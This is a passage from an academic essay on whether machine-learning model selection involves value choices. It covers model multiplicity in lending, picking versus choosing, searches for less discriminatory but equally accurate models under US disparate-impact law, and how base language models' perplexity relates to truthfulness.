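The more modest claim that every learning method relies on assumptions still holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) that the theorems treat learning methods as purely driven by data. In practice, developers also supply assumptions about the task, and these can rest on factual knowledge. For example, the designers of the digit reader built in the assumption that a digit remains the same digit when it moves slightly to one side, which is a belief about images that evidence can support. Dotan's 2018 paper holds that values remain essential even when we restrict the range of possible data, as people do in practice. But this would need a separate argument, because the theorem's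 result depends on averaging over every possibility.

### How far the facts fix the answer

Once people have agreed on the outcome, the population, the inputs and the score, which of two models scores better is a matter of fact. With enough data, a developer can find a good model without consulting anybody's values. Suppose the bank writes down 1,000 rules in advance and counts each rule's errors on 8,000 randomly drawn loans. By a standard result in statistics, the rule with the fewest errors has at least a 95% chance of having a true error rate within about five percentage points of the lowest among the 1,000. This holds whatever the borrowers are like, though it doesn't guarantee that any of the rules is good.

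People who disagree about the measure can sometimes still agree on which model is better. If a new model missed 10 of the 100 people who are ill and raised only 20 false alarms, it would be at least as good as both A and B, no matter how bad one considers a miss. People who can't agree on an exact value for r may also agree that it is above 1.33, which is enough to choose B over A.

Several of these choices matter less as a model approaches the optimum. If a model gave the true probability for every possible record, the choice between squared error and logarithmic loss wouldn't matter, and each clinic could apply its own threshold. The mix of patients wouldn't matter either, as long as people with the same record had the same risk everywhere. The choice of outcome and inputs would still matter. For example, a perfect forecast of health costs would still predict only costs.

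## Whether choosing between equally accurate models is a value choice

Step 3 of the argument, that a developer can choose the most accurate model without making a value choice, is right if one model is clearly ahead on an agreed measure. But the bank usually has several models that its tests can't separate. Suppose the bank would refuse Nina a loan if it used the model trained with seed 1, but grant it if it used an equally accurate model trained with seed 2. If it uses the first model, it can't justify the refusal to her by citing accuracy, because the second model is just as accurate.

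Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning the argument from underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which option to take. Applied to models, it has six premises:

1. Several models tie on the evidence.
2. They differ in ways that matter to people.
3. The developer deploys one of them.
4. The evidence does not select that one.
5. So something else selects it.
6. Whatever selects it is a value judgement.

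If all six premises hold, the bank made a value choice when it chose a model, and step 3 is false. Each premise is open to an objection, and some of the objections seriously weaken the argument.

### Whether the tie is real and whether it matters

Testing on more data might show that one model is more accurate, and an average of several models would probably make fewer mistakes than a single model. But the bank has to decide about Nina with the records it has, and averaging a different set of models could still change the result for a few applicants. A developer with plenty of data and computing power can reduce the number of applicants affected, but rarely to zero.

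If two equally accurate programs each mislabel a different photograph of a cat, few people will care which photograph it is, but in lending the differences between models often matter. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. They think multiplicity probably explains much of this spread if the bureaus have similar information and are all trying to predict default. Gaps in one bureau's records could account for some of it.

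Models with identical predictions can also differ in ways that matter. One may refuse Nina because of her debts, which she can pay off, and another because she is new in her job, which only time will change. Black and colleagues suggest that developers look for models whose refusals people can do something about. The choice can even affect people who never apply for anything. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) point out that someone whose record is in the training data may face a high risk of a privacy leak under one model but not under another that is equally accurate. So the second premise is true of some groups of tied models and false of others, and a developer has to examine the models to find out whether it holds.

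### Deploying nothing

The bank doesn't have to deploy any of the tied models. It could scrap the project or let the system abstain whenever the models disagree, but Nina would still need an answer. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that abstaining often means taking no action, so abstaining on a loan application amounts to refusing it. If the bank instead passes her case to a loan officer, another officer might have decided differently, just as another model might have. If it scraps the project, it returns to its previous way of deciding, which also favoured some applicants over others.

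The third premise therefore needs a small correction. The developer need not deploy one of the tied models, but some procedure has to handle each case, even if only by abstaining, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which procedure to use.

### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists choosing between theories that fit the data equally well often appeal to other qualities. In a 1977 essay, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. If simplicity is a sign of truth, the bank could break a tie by choosing the simplest model, without making a moral judgement.

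Choosing the simplest model often fails to break the tie because the tied models are equally simple. Two neural networks that differ only in their random seed have the same number of weights. The four linear rules that each got 75 of 100 cases right all had the same form, and so did the 78 scoring rules from Catalonia.

When one model is simpler, it's doubtful that this makes it more likely to be right. Simple models often predict new cases better than complicated ones when data are scarce. But the bank has already tested both models on loans that neither had seen, so their scores should already reflect much of that advantage. If the bank still prefers the simpler model, it is probably because customers and auditors can understand it, which is a good reason but one that concerns what matters to people.

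Philosophers have also questioned the list itself. Kuhn thought that two scientists who accept all five qualities can still disagree because they weigh them differently. Larry Laudan argued that several of the traditional virtues have nothing to do with truth. Scope is an example, since a theory that covers more has more chances to be wrong. Helen Longino proposed a rival list that included novelty, and argued that demanding consistency with accepted theories can preserve any prejudices in them. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, uses the term "boundary challenge" for the doubt about whether anyone can separate epistemic from non-epistemic values. The case against step 3 doesn't depend on settling that doubt, because the epistemic qualities leave many models tied even if the boundary is perfectly sharp.

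### Picking and choosing

A more serious difficulty is that the bank could choose between the models by tossing a coin. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, observes that many arguments for values in science don't show that values are strictly indispensable, because a random or arbitrary decision could in principle take their place. If so, the bank can choose between the models without relying on either evidence or a value judgement, and the sixth premise is false.

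The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described this kind of selection in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when we are indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which you may take one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one. Picking requires only that the reasons be evenly balanced, which can happen even when a great deal is at stake.

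Picking also differs from drawing lots. According to *The Concept of Picking*, someone who picks falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons, while a lottery is a formal procedure. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists four things people can do when the reasons they know of don't single out an option: pick, randomise, defer or judge. An engineer who types 1 as the seed because it is the first number that comes to mind is picking, while one who writes a program to draw a seed by lot is randomising.

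But picking requires indifference, and a tie in accuracy doesn't establish that. *Why Be Random?* describes a familiar view in decision theory on which it is rational to randomise only between options that look equally attractive. Suppose the models with seeds 1 and 2 make the same number of mistakes, but the first wrongly refuses young doctors and the second wrongly refuses retired shopkeepers. To call these models equally attractive, the bank has to compare what the refusals mean for each group, which requires judging who matters and how much.

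Philosophers often test whether someone is indifferent between two options by making one slightly better. If one of the sweets were a little larger, you would take it. If the bank were indifferent between its two models, it should be willing to choose one because it saved a dollar a year in electricity. Most people would think that a poor reason to refuse the doctors instead of the shopkeepers, which suggests that the models were never equal in the way the sweets were.

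Chang (2017) asks what happens when reasons run out in hard choices, and considers the tempting explanation that we merely lack information. Whether or not this explains hard choices in general, it fits many developers well. A developer who has never checked whom each of two equally accurate models refuses has no preference between them, but only because they lack the relevant facts.

Randomising also can't replace every value judgement. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* responds to the suggestion of randomising by arguing that scientists have to weigh the outcomes of possible errors and can't do this without values, which is again the argument from inductive risk. A coin toss can settle which of two models to use, but not how many wrongly refused customers the bank should accept to avoid one default.

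### Developers who don't know they have a choice

Many developers neither deliberately choose among equally accurate models nor pick one at random. Ganesh and colleagues regard the random seed as inherently arbitrary, but they also describe developers who adopt a component because it is popular, or a network design because their software makes it easy to use. It sounds odd to say that a developer who has never heard of multiplicity has chosen between equally accurate models.

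Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary from random selection. They call a selection arbitrary if nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance. They quote the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who write that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned". A bank that draws lots between equally accurate models has decided that a lottery is an acceptable way to divide the risk of a wrong refusal, while a bank that keeps the first model without thinking has not made that decision.

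The objection therefore succeeds against the sixth premise as it stands. In an arbitrary selection, a habit or a default setting determines which model is used, and neither is a judgement. But a selection can lack a justification even if nobody thought about it. A hospital might offer donated kidneys to patients in alphabetical order because its software happens to sort them that way. Nobody there would have judged that Mr Adams should come before Mrs Young, but the hospital still could not justify putting her last.

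How much a developer should do about multiplicity depends partly on how hard it is to train more models. The bank could retrain its small model with a new seed in minutes. Ganesh and colleagues mention HireVue, a recruitment company whose models assess written answers and video interviews, and whose clients include more than a third of the Fortune 100. They consider it impractical to train enough models of that kind to capture multiplicity. A developer in that position may have no second model to compare, but it can still decide how far employers should rely on the first.

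### Values before the tie

In the argument so far, values matter only when models are equally accurate. Brown (2013), in *Values in Science beyond Underdetermination and Inductive Risk*, objects to this kind of argument. He finds the same assumption in the arguments from underdetermination and inductive risk, and calls it the lexical priority of evidence over values. It means that values may count only among options that the evidence leaves open, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. The rule is meant to stop people from believing what they would like to be true. Brown accepts that this is a real danger, but he thinks that the rule is a mistake, that we can avoid wishful thinking without it, and that values have a deeper role in science.

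The health-cost algorithm supports his view. Its developers could have collected every equally accurate model of cost and chosen the least harmful, but it would still have been a model of cost. The decision to predict cost did most to exclude sick patients, and it came before anyone measured accuracy. Which of the bank's models tie also depends on an earlier decision about how to weigh a wrong refusal against a default.

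Giving up the rule makes lenders much harder to persuade, though. Black and colleagues can tell a lender concerned only with accuracy that it may be able to have a fairer or more understandable model that is just as accurate. This is persuasive because the lender gives up nothing. Anyone who thinks that fairness can also outweigh accuracy has to convince the lender to accept more mistakes.

Values can guide a bank's choice of model without affecting how it counts the model's errors. For example, a bank may knowingly use a model that is right 87% of the time instead of one that is right 88% of the time, because customers can more easily contest the less accurate model's refusals. It would be wishful thinking if that preference also led the bank to report that the model is right 88% of the time.

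### Whom an arbitrary decision wrongs

According to Black and colleagues, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman hold that arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions is a problem only when it excludes a person from opportunities across the board, for example because all lenders use the same algorithm. On this view, the bank's refusal doesn't wrong Nina just because accuracy can't justify it.

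They first consider what Nina could complain about. She might say that the bank used a model that served its own aims badly, since she would have repaid. But the bank has no duty to her to pursue its profits efficiently. If it refused her because of her race, or used different criteria from those it had promised, it would have wronged her through discrimination or a broken promise, not through arbitrariness. A single lender with odd criteria does limited harm because she can apply to another lender.

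The choice of model can matter more when many lenders share it. Suppose that 60% of the comparable models would refuse Nina and that she applies to ten lenders. If each lender draws its own model independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. If all ten share one randomly drawn model, the chance is 60%. She would get six refusals on average in both cases, but in the first she will almost certainly get a loan somewhere. Real lenders' models are not independent, because they learn from similar data, so the benefit of having many lenders will be smaller than this.

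Creel and Hellman recommend randomisation as a remedy even when an algorithm serves a company's aims well, because the company's own interest may not justify a harm as serious as being shut out of a whole market.

Black and colleagues take arbitrariness more seriously in itself. They read American credit laws as premised on the idea that lenders should have good reasons for how they make important decisions, whether or not the customer can go elsewhere. They propose that developers first write down and defend what they require of a model besides accuracy. A lender might demand at least 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal rates of correct positive predictions across demographic groups. If several models meet the requirements, the developer can combine or select them in one of three ways:

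- Take a majority vote of the models on each case. This suits governments, which have a special legal duty to be consistent.
- Draw a model at random for each new decision. This suits frequent decisions with low stakes, such as which advertisement to show. If 70% of the models predict that a user prefers advertisements for credit cards and 30% predict cars, the user will see a mixture in those proportions.
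- Draw one model at random and use it for everybody. This suits lenders and employers, provided that each company draws its own.

No method is best for every purpose. A majority vote makes a single bank's decisions less dependent on luck, but if all ten lenders adopted the same vote, every one of them would refuse Nina. The bank has to decide whether it matters more to treat her consistently with its other customers or to leave her a better chance elsewhere.

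### What lay people prefer

Meyer and colleagues tested whether people subject to such decisions share the experts' worries. In a preliminary survey, 199 people rated 18 scenarios for how much was at stake and how uncertain the right answer was. The researchers selected eight of these scenarios for the main study, including cancer screening, tax audits, job probation and upgrades to first class on a flight.

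The main study had 358 participants, all U.S. adults recruited online. Participants first learned what multiplicity is and had to pass a comprehension check. Each then read one scenario in which an AI system agreed with human experts most of the time. They rated on seven-point scales whether the system would make good decisions, whether it would make fair decisions, whether its use was appropriate, and whether they would feel comfortable with it making decisions about them. They then learned that a second system agreed with the experts just as often but disagreed with the first about some cases, and they answered the same questions again.

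Average ratings barely changed, and the change was not statistically significant, whatever the stakes or the uncertainty of the task. An exploratory analysis found that ratings of the decisions themselves fell slightly, by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. This is almost the reverse of the usual philosophical complaint, which is more about the procedure than the outcomes.

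Participants had much stronger views about what to do when the two systems disagreed. Each made eight choices between two randomly selected methods, some of which came with a small cost, such as $5 added to the price of an airline ticket. If people had no preference, they would have chosen each method about half the times it was offered.

| What to do when the two systems disagree | How often people chose it when offered |
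|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the better outcome | about 58% |
| Keep using the original system | about 42% |
| Give the person the worse outcome | about 33% |
| Decide at random | 28% |

The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high. Before participants saw the list, they described in their own words what they would do, and 244 of the 358 mentioned a human, while only ten suggested chance. The preference was therefore not an effect of the list.

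These answers conflict with the advice of philosophers who favour lotteries. Meyer and colleagues point out that people liked the lottery significantly less than keeping the original system, even though the two are equally unpredictable to someone who encounters the system only once and knows nothing about either model. People may value a system that would give the same answer tomorrow, or they may believe that machine learning should be able to find the right answer and that tossing a coin means giving up. Many may also have favoured a human because they expected to be able to plead their case, although a second expert might have disagreed with the first.

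No participant in the study was in Nina's position, because the researchers never told anyone that their own result depended on which system the company used. Meyer and colleagues expect that fairness ratings would fall if participants were told this. A survey also can't settle whether a lottery *is* fair. But most people evidently care how a company resolves such disagreements, which makes it harder for a company to treat its models as interchangeable.

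### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who say that value choices in machine learning are unavoidable may be making any of three claims:

- Every developer weighs values when selecting a model.
- Every selection has consequences that people can judge by their values.
- Every justification of a selection relies on values.

An engineer at the bank might require at least 85% accuracy, train a model with seed 1, find that it is right 88% of the time, and deploy it without training another.

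This engineer's case shows that the claim about what developers do is false. Nobody weighed Nina's interests against anyone else's, and the engineer may not have known that a different seed could change Nina's result. Whoever set the 85% minimum may have considered how much harm the mistakes would do, or may equally have copied the figure from an earlier project. A model's behaviour therefore does not show that its developers wanted it to behave that way.

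The claim about consequences is true of the engineer's model, since it rejects some people whom the other model would have accepted, and we can ask whether that is good or bad. But the claim implies very little about developers, because we can ask the same about the consequences of a drought, which nobody chose.

The argument from underdetermination supports the claim about justification. When Nina asks why the bank uses this model, the engineer can answer that it is right 88% of the time. That justifies using a model at least this good, but it would justify seed 2 just as well. The engineer might add that seed 2 makes as many mistakes, so accepting Nina would have meant misjudging somebody else. This sensible defence assumes that one mistake is as bad as another. If the engineer says instead that comparing more models wasn't worth the time, the engineer is weighing that time against the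 applicants' interest in a second look. The bank could also take Creel and Hellman's view and say that it owes Nina no reason for breaking a tie one way rather than the other, but that is a moral position that they had to argue for.

By this reasoning, even a shopper who takes one of 20 identical tins of soup makes a value choice, because the shopper can defend it only by assuming that the tins don't differ in any way that matters. But nobody would dispute that assumption, whereas Nina has good reason to dispute the bank's. Such disputes become rarer as models agree more. Where models are nearly always right, as in reading handwritten digits, a developer who picks one without thinking will seldom have to defend the choice. In lending or predicting reoffending, where far more people's results can depend on which model is chosen, step 3 is false even for a developer who never thought about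 values.

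## Searching for the less discriminatory of equally accurate models

A developer who has two equally accurate models can compare whom they reject and choose between them on that basis. Researchers have studied this most closely in lending, hiring and public services, largely because of an American legal doctrine called disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but puts a legally protected group, such as women or Black applicants, at a disadvantage. Such a practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate, unless it serves a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not serve equally well.

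In a disparate impact lawsuit, the plaintiff first shows a disparity. The company then shows a business reason for the practice, for example that its model predicts default. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity.

### The same number of errors, spread differently

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that not every task has a single most accurate model. If every task did, any alternative with less disparity would make more mistakes, and a lender could usually defeat the third step. Emily Black and Solon Barocas also co-wrote *Model Multiplicity*, whose argument the 2024 paper applies to groups.

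Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 25 of each would repay. Two models are each 80% accurate. The first wrongly approves ten men and wrongly refuses ten women, so it approves 70% of the men and 30% of the women. The second wrongly approves five men and five women and wrongly refuses five of each, so it approves half of the men and half of the women.

Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less of it "almost always exists". They reason from probability. Models in these fields make many errors, researchers have found large sets of comparable models in experiments, and a developer who isn't looking for the model with the smallest disparity is very unlikely to have chosen it. If the bank picked one of 1,000 comparable models without regard to disparity, and no two had the same gap, there would be a 99.9% chance that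 another had a smaller gap.

This argument is good, but it supports only a weak conclusion. The other model's gap might be only a hundredth of a percentage point smaller, and the bank might never find that model. Black and colleagues accept that a search may not reduce the gap much, especially if the original model makes few errors that another model could shift to other people.

### Four public programmes

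The main evidence that a large reduction in disparity can come with almost no loss of accuracy is from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They used data from three projects with public agencies and from DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classrooms. In each case, they assumed the programme could help only a limited number of people or inspect only a limited number of buildings.

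| What the model predicts | Size of dataset | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will be booked into jail within a year (Kansas) | 61,192 people | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Which rental properties will have a violation (San Jose) | 4,593 properties | 500 | Richer and poorer areas |
| Which students will not return to school (El Salvador) | 801,242 students | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade and others |
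| Which classroom projects will miss their funding goal (United States) | 210,310 projects | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to have the predicted problem. They measured fairness by recall, the share of a group's problem cases that the programme reached. Before any correction, recall in the jail data was about 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in the school data was as high as 250%.

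Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off, so that recall was equal and the number of places stayed the same. Suppose that 600 white and 400 non-white people will be booked into jail, and that the top 500 scores include 180 of these white people and 80 of these non-white people. Recall is then 30% and 20%. If the programme uses new cut-offs and selects 156 and 104 instead, recall is 26% in both groups, and it still reaches 260 people who need it.

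They set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Disparities shrank substantially, while precision changed by no more than one percentage point on any task, and none of these changes in precision was statistically significant. With only five to ten test periods per task, the tests could have missed a small loss, and one point of precision in El Salvador means 100 students. But such a loss would be small compared with the disparities the new cut-offs removed.

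The study is weaker evidence for searching among equally accurate models. In the first test on the jail data, every uncorrected model had a significant racial disparity, and Rodolfa and colleagues concluded that measuring disparities while selecting a model would not have been enough. The improvement came from using separate cut-offs for each group, which requires the programme to know each person's group when it decides. An American lender or employer that set cut-offs by race would risk a claim of disparate treatment, which usually means intentional discrimination.

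### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues avoid this risk by using data on race or sex only to test finished models, not as an input. They propose that companies in employment, housing and credit be legally required to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using one with a disparate impact. Developers already try many models to find an accurate one, and could compare the models' disparities at the same time. A rejected applicant lacks the data and computing power to do this.

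Courts have usually left it to the plaintiff to present an alternative. But Black and colleagues point out that several appeals courts in the early 1970s expected the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed. When their paper was written, no court had ruled on whether companies have a duty to search for alternative algorithms.

Their main example is Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers and agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for alternatives by trying different training settings and subsets of the model's inputs. To decide which alternatives were comparable, it estimated how much the original model's average error could vary by chance. One alternative reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants and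 stayed within 10 points of the original on Upstart's own error measure, a range meant to cover 68% of the chance variation. Another reduced them further but was only within 20 points, the 95% range.

Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The two sides disagreed about ε, the margin within which models count as equally accurate. Upstart had a point, since a difference too small for the test to detect could still cost a large lender money. But the monitor warned that companies that set the margin too narrowly will rarely adopt an alternative. Black and colleagues, two of whom had advised a civil rights group involved in the monitorship, want companies to have to justify their margin. The search also took nearly two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the original model.

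### Whether the reduction lasts

A model that looks fairer on past applicants may not be fairer to future ones. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates this with a rule that approves only those people in the lender's old records who repaid, but approves everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity among the new applicants, but no lender could use it.

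They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, for instance by asking whether a plaintiff's model is so complicated that it has probably memorised the data. Accuracy is especially hard to check after a lender starts using a model, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

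To see whether reductions in the gap carry over to new data, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each method, varying either the training sample or the random seed. They repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested that model on another set. The table compares the chosen models with the average model on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Utility is the share of actual positives the model finds, minus a weighted share of false alarms.

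| Type of model and what varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest (many trees combined), training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest, seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |

The gap shrank in all four cases. Predictions improved with random forests but got noticeably worse with logistic regression. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

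Even a successful search often missed the best candidate. On the Adult data, the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the new records in 30% to 73% of trials. On the German data, this happened in at most 1.8% of trials, compared with 1% for a random pick among 100 models. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a company for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. They also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known fast method works in every case. But a company that knew the true probabilities could quickly get very close to it, so the difficulty is a weak reason not to search.

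*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for regulators who have limited data. It tests whether the data contradict the null hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists. To count as an alternative, a model must be at least as accurate for *both* groups, which excludes models that close a gap by making worse predictions for the better-off group.

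### How little the selections may differ

Thousands of equally accurate models may select nearly the same people. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider programmes with fewer places than qualified candidates, and call two selections equally good if they include the same number of qualified people. If 50 of 100 candidates are qualified, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill 25 places with 21 qualified people and 4 unqualified people.

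Jain and colleagues tested how many of these possibilities a developer would find, using a partly synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health-cost scores. In one setting, a care programme had room for 250 of 1,000 patients, and 320 were qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the next year. The researchers produced many comparable models in four ways, such as resampling the data or slightly altering the weights, and each model selected the 250 patients it scored highest. In one case, 999 models produced only about 54 different selections.

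Two of these selections treated 95% to 99% of patients alike, depending on the method. At 95%, they gave 25 of the 250 places to different people. Two selections drawn at random from all the equally good ones would agree on 80% of patients and differ in 100 places. Because places were scarce, any single selection missed about 32% of the qualified patients. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were not in any selection that a given method produced, so a hospital could not have reached them by switching between those models. Racial disparity persisted even in the least discriminatory selections, where the Black patients had 12% to 19% more active chronic illnesses than the white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected.

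The comparison with all equally good selections sets a somewhat unrealistic standard for the models, because nobody could draw up most of those selections without knowing in advance who would fall ill. The example with 50 men and 50 women has the same limitation. It shows that errors *could* fall on other people, but not that a model trained on the available data would distribute them that way. The differences among models that developers can actually train are a better guide to what a search can achieve. Jain and colleagues also tried giving most places to the highest scorers and allocating the rest by weighted lottery. This varied the selections more than most of the modelling methods did, and precision fell by at most two percentage points.

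### Where a trade-off begins

Laufer and colleagues calculate how accurate a set of decisions can be before equal selection rates become impossible. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women would repay. A lender that made no mistakes would approve 60% of the men and 50% of the women. To close the gap, it would have to get 100 decisions wrong, for example by refusing 100 men who would repay, and it would then be 95% accurate. So if a lender is right 95% of the time or less, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap. Few lenders' models are that accurate, so Laufer and colleagues think this limit will seldom help a company in court.

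But a lender can't know in advance who will repay, so in practice the trade-off begins earlier. Suppose its model already gives the true probabilities for the data it has, and it approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. Any change to those decisions adds expected mistakes, though at first only a few. If the lender approves 100 more people who each have a 49% chance of repaying, it can expect 51 mistakes, compared with 49 if it rejects them. If their chance is only 30%, it can expect 70 mistakes instead of 30. Small reductions in disparity can therefore lower accuracy too little to measure, while closing a wide gap may lower it substantially.

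Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. When a programme has few places, many people just below the cut-off need help about as much as those just above it, so swapping some of them reduces accuracy only slightly. They expect larger losses of accuracy in programmes that reach further down the list, or where the data are much less predictive for one group than for another.

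The trade-off also depends on what the lender wants. Black and colleagues note that a lender worried about defaults may require an alternative to have the same rate of wrong approvals as well as the same accuracy. Each added requirement leaves fewer models to choose from. Reducing the disparity for one group may also increase it for another, and the lender can't use accuracy to decide whose disparity matters more. Even when a lender can reduce a disparity with no measurable loss of accuracy or anything else it wants, its reason for preferring that model is still a value judgement. Black and colleagues would sometimes have regulators consider a less accurate model if it greatly reduced a severe disparity.

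### Whether the search is itself discrimination

Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models and picks the one that approves more women. This model rejects Tom, whom the other would have approved. Tom can object that the lender chose the model because of how it treats men and women, the kind of reason that discrimination law is supposed to exclude.

Critics can cite *Ricci*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The city threw out the results of a promotion exam because almost everyone due for promotion was white, and the Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. In 2023, the Court also struck down admissions policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina under which race could decide whether an applicant got in.

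Black and colleagues answer that no single model was the correct one, so nobody could legitimately expect the lender to use a particular one. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam that the city had promised to use, while a lender that compares models before adopting one breaks no such promise. The chosen model also doesn't take race or sex as an input, so it doesn't decide any application on that basis.

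This reply shows that Tom has lost nothing he was entitled to. But by itself it would also excuse a lender that deliberately picked the model that refused the most women, since that lender could also say that no model was the correct one. To distinguish the two lenders, Black and colleagues need the further premise that removing unnecessary barriers for disadvantaged groups is a legitimate aim, which they find in the purpose of the civil rights laws. Someone who thinks lenders should never consider group outcomes will reject that premise, and the existence of many equally accurate models doesn't show who is right.

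### American law in 2026

Laufer and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, several federal and state regulators had told companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Federal policy then reversed. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC.

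The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) followed with a new rule on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule removes a standard that had been in the credit regulations since 1977 and declares that the act does not recognise disparate impact. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the bureau argues that the act's wording, unlike that of some other discrimination laws, doesn't provide for it. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading.

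The order and the rule do not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing. Federal agencies can stop bringing such cases, but rejected applicants can still sue. Leung (2026) adds that California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact under state law. A lender therefore still has a legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model when it offers mortgages anywhere in the country or car loans in New Jersey. For car loans in a state without such a law, the lender can largely decide for itself whether to search, unless a court rejects the bureau's reading.

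## Whether a language model is neutral before alignment tuning

Step 4 of the argument is that a base model is the most accurate model for its task, or close to it, and that its developers found it without making value choices. But a model can predict text very well and still give false or partisan answers.

### What a base model learns to predict

Developers usually report a base model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 25% after "I really", and "chocolate" 4% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.22. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss,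 which here is 10, so on average the model was as uncertain as somebody guessing among ten equally likely words. If it had given "chocolate" 32% instead of 4%, its perplexity would have been 5.

A model gets the lowest perplexity by matching how often people write each continuation. Suppose "The moon landings were" is followed by "faked" 70% of the time on a conspiracy forum and 1% of the time in an encyclopedia, perhaps in a quotation. The best predictor gives "faked" a probability of 70% after a page of forum posts and 1% after a page of encyclopedia text. A model that still gave it 1% on the forum would be closer to the truth about the moon, but its average loss on that word would be about 2.6 nats higher, so training would move it towards 70%.

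If the words come without any context, the best prediction is an average across the kinds of text, weighted by how much there is of each. If a fifth of the relevant text comes from forums, "faked" gets about 15%. If the developer deletes half of the forum posts before training, "faked" gets about 9%. Nobody has tuned either model, and each is the best possible predictor of its own corpus, the body of text it learned from, so the facts determine the best model only after somebody has chosen the corpus.

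Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that models that predict text better can give less truthful answers. They asked models 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. However, they wrote the questions to elicit false answers and dropped many that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, consistently answered correctly, so the result doesn't mean that large base models are usually wrong.

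### What a single predictive score captures

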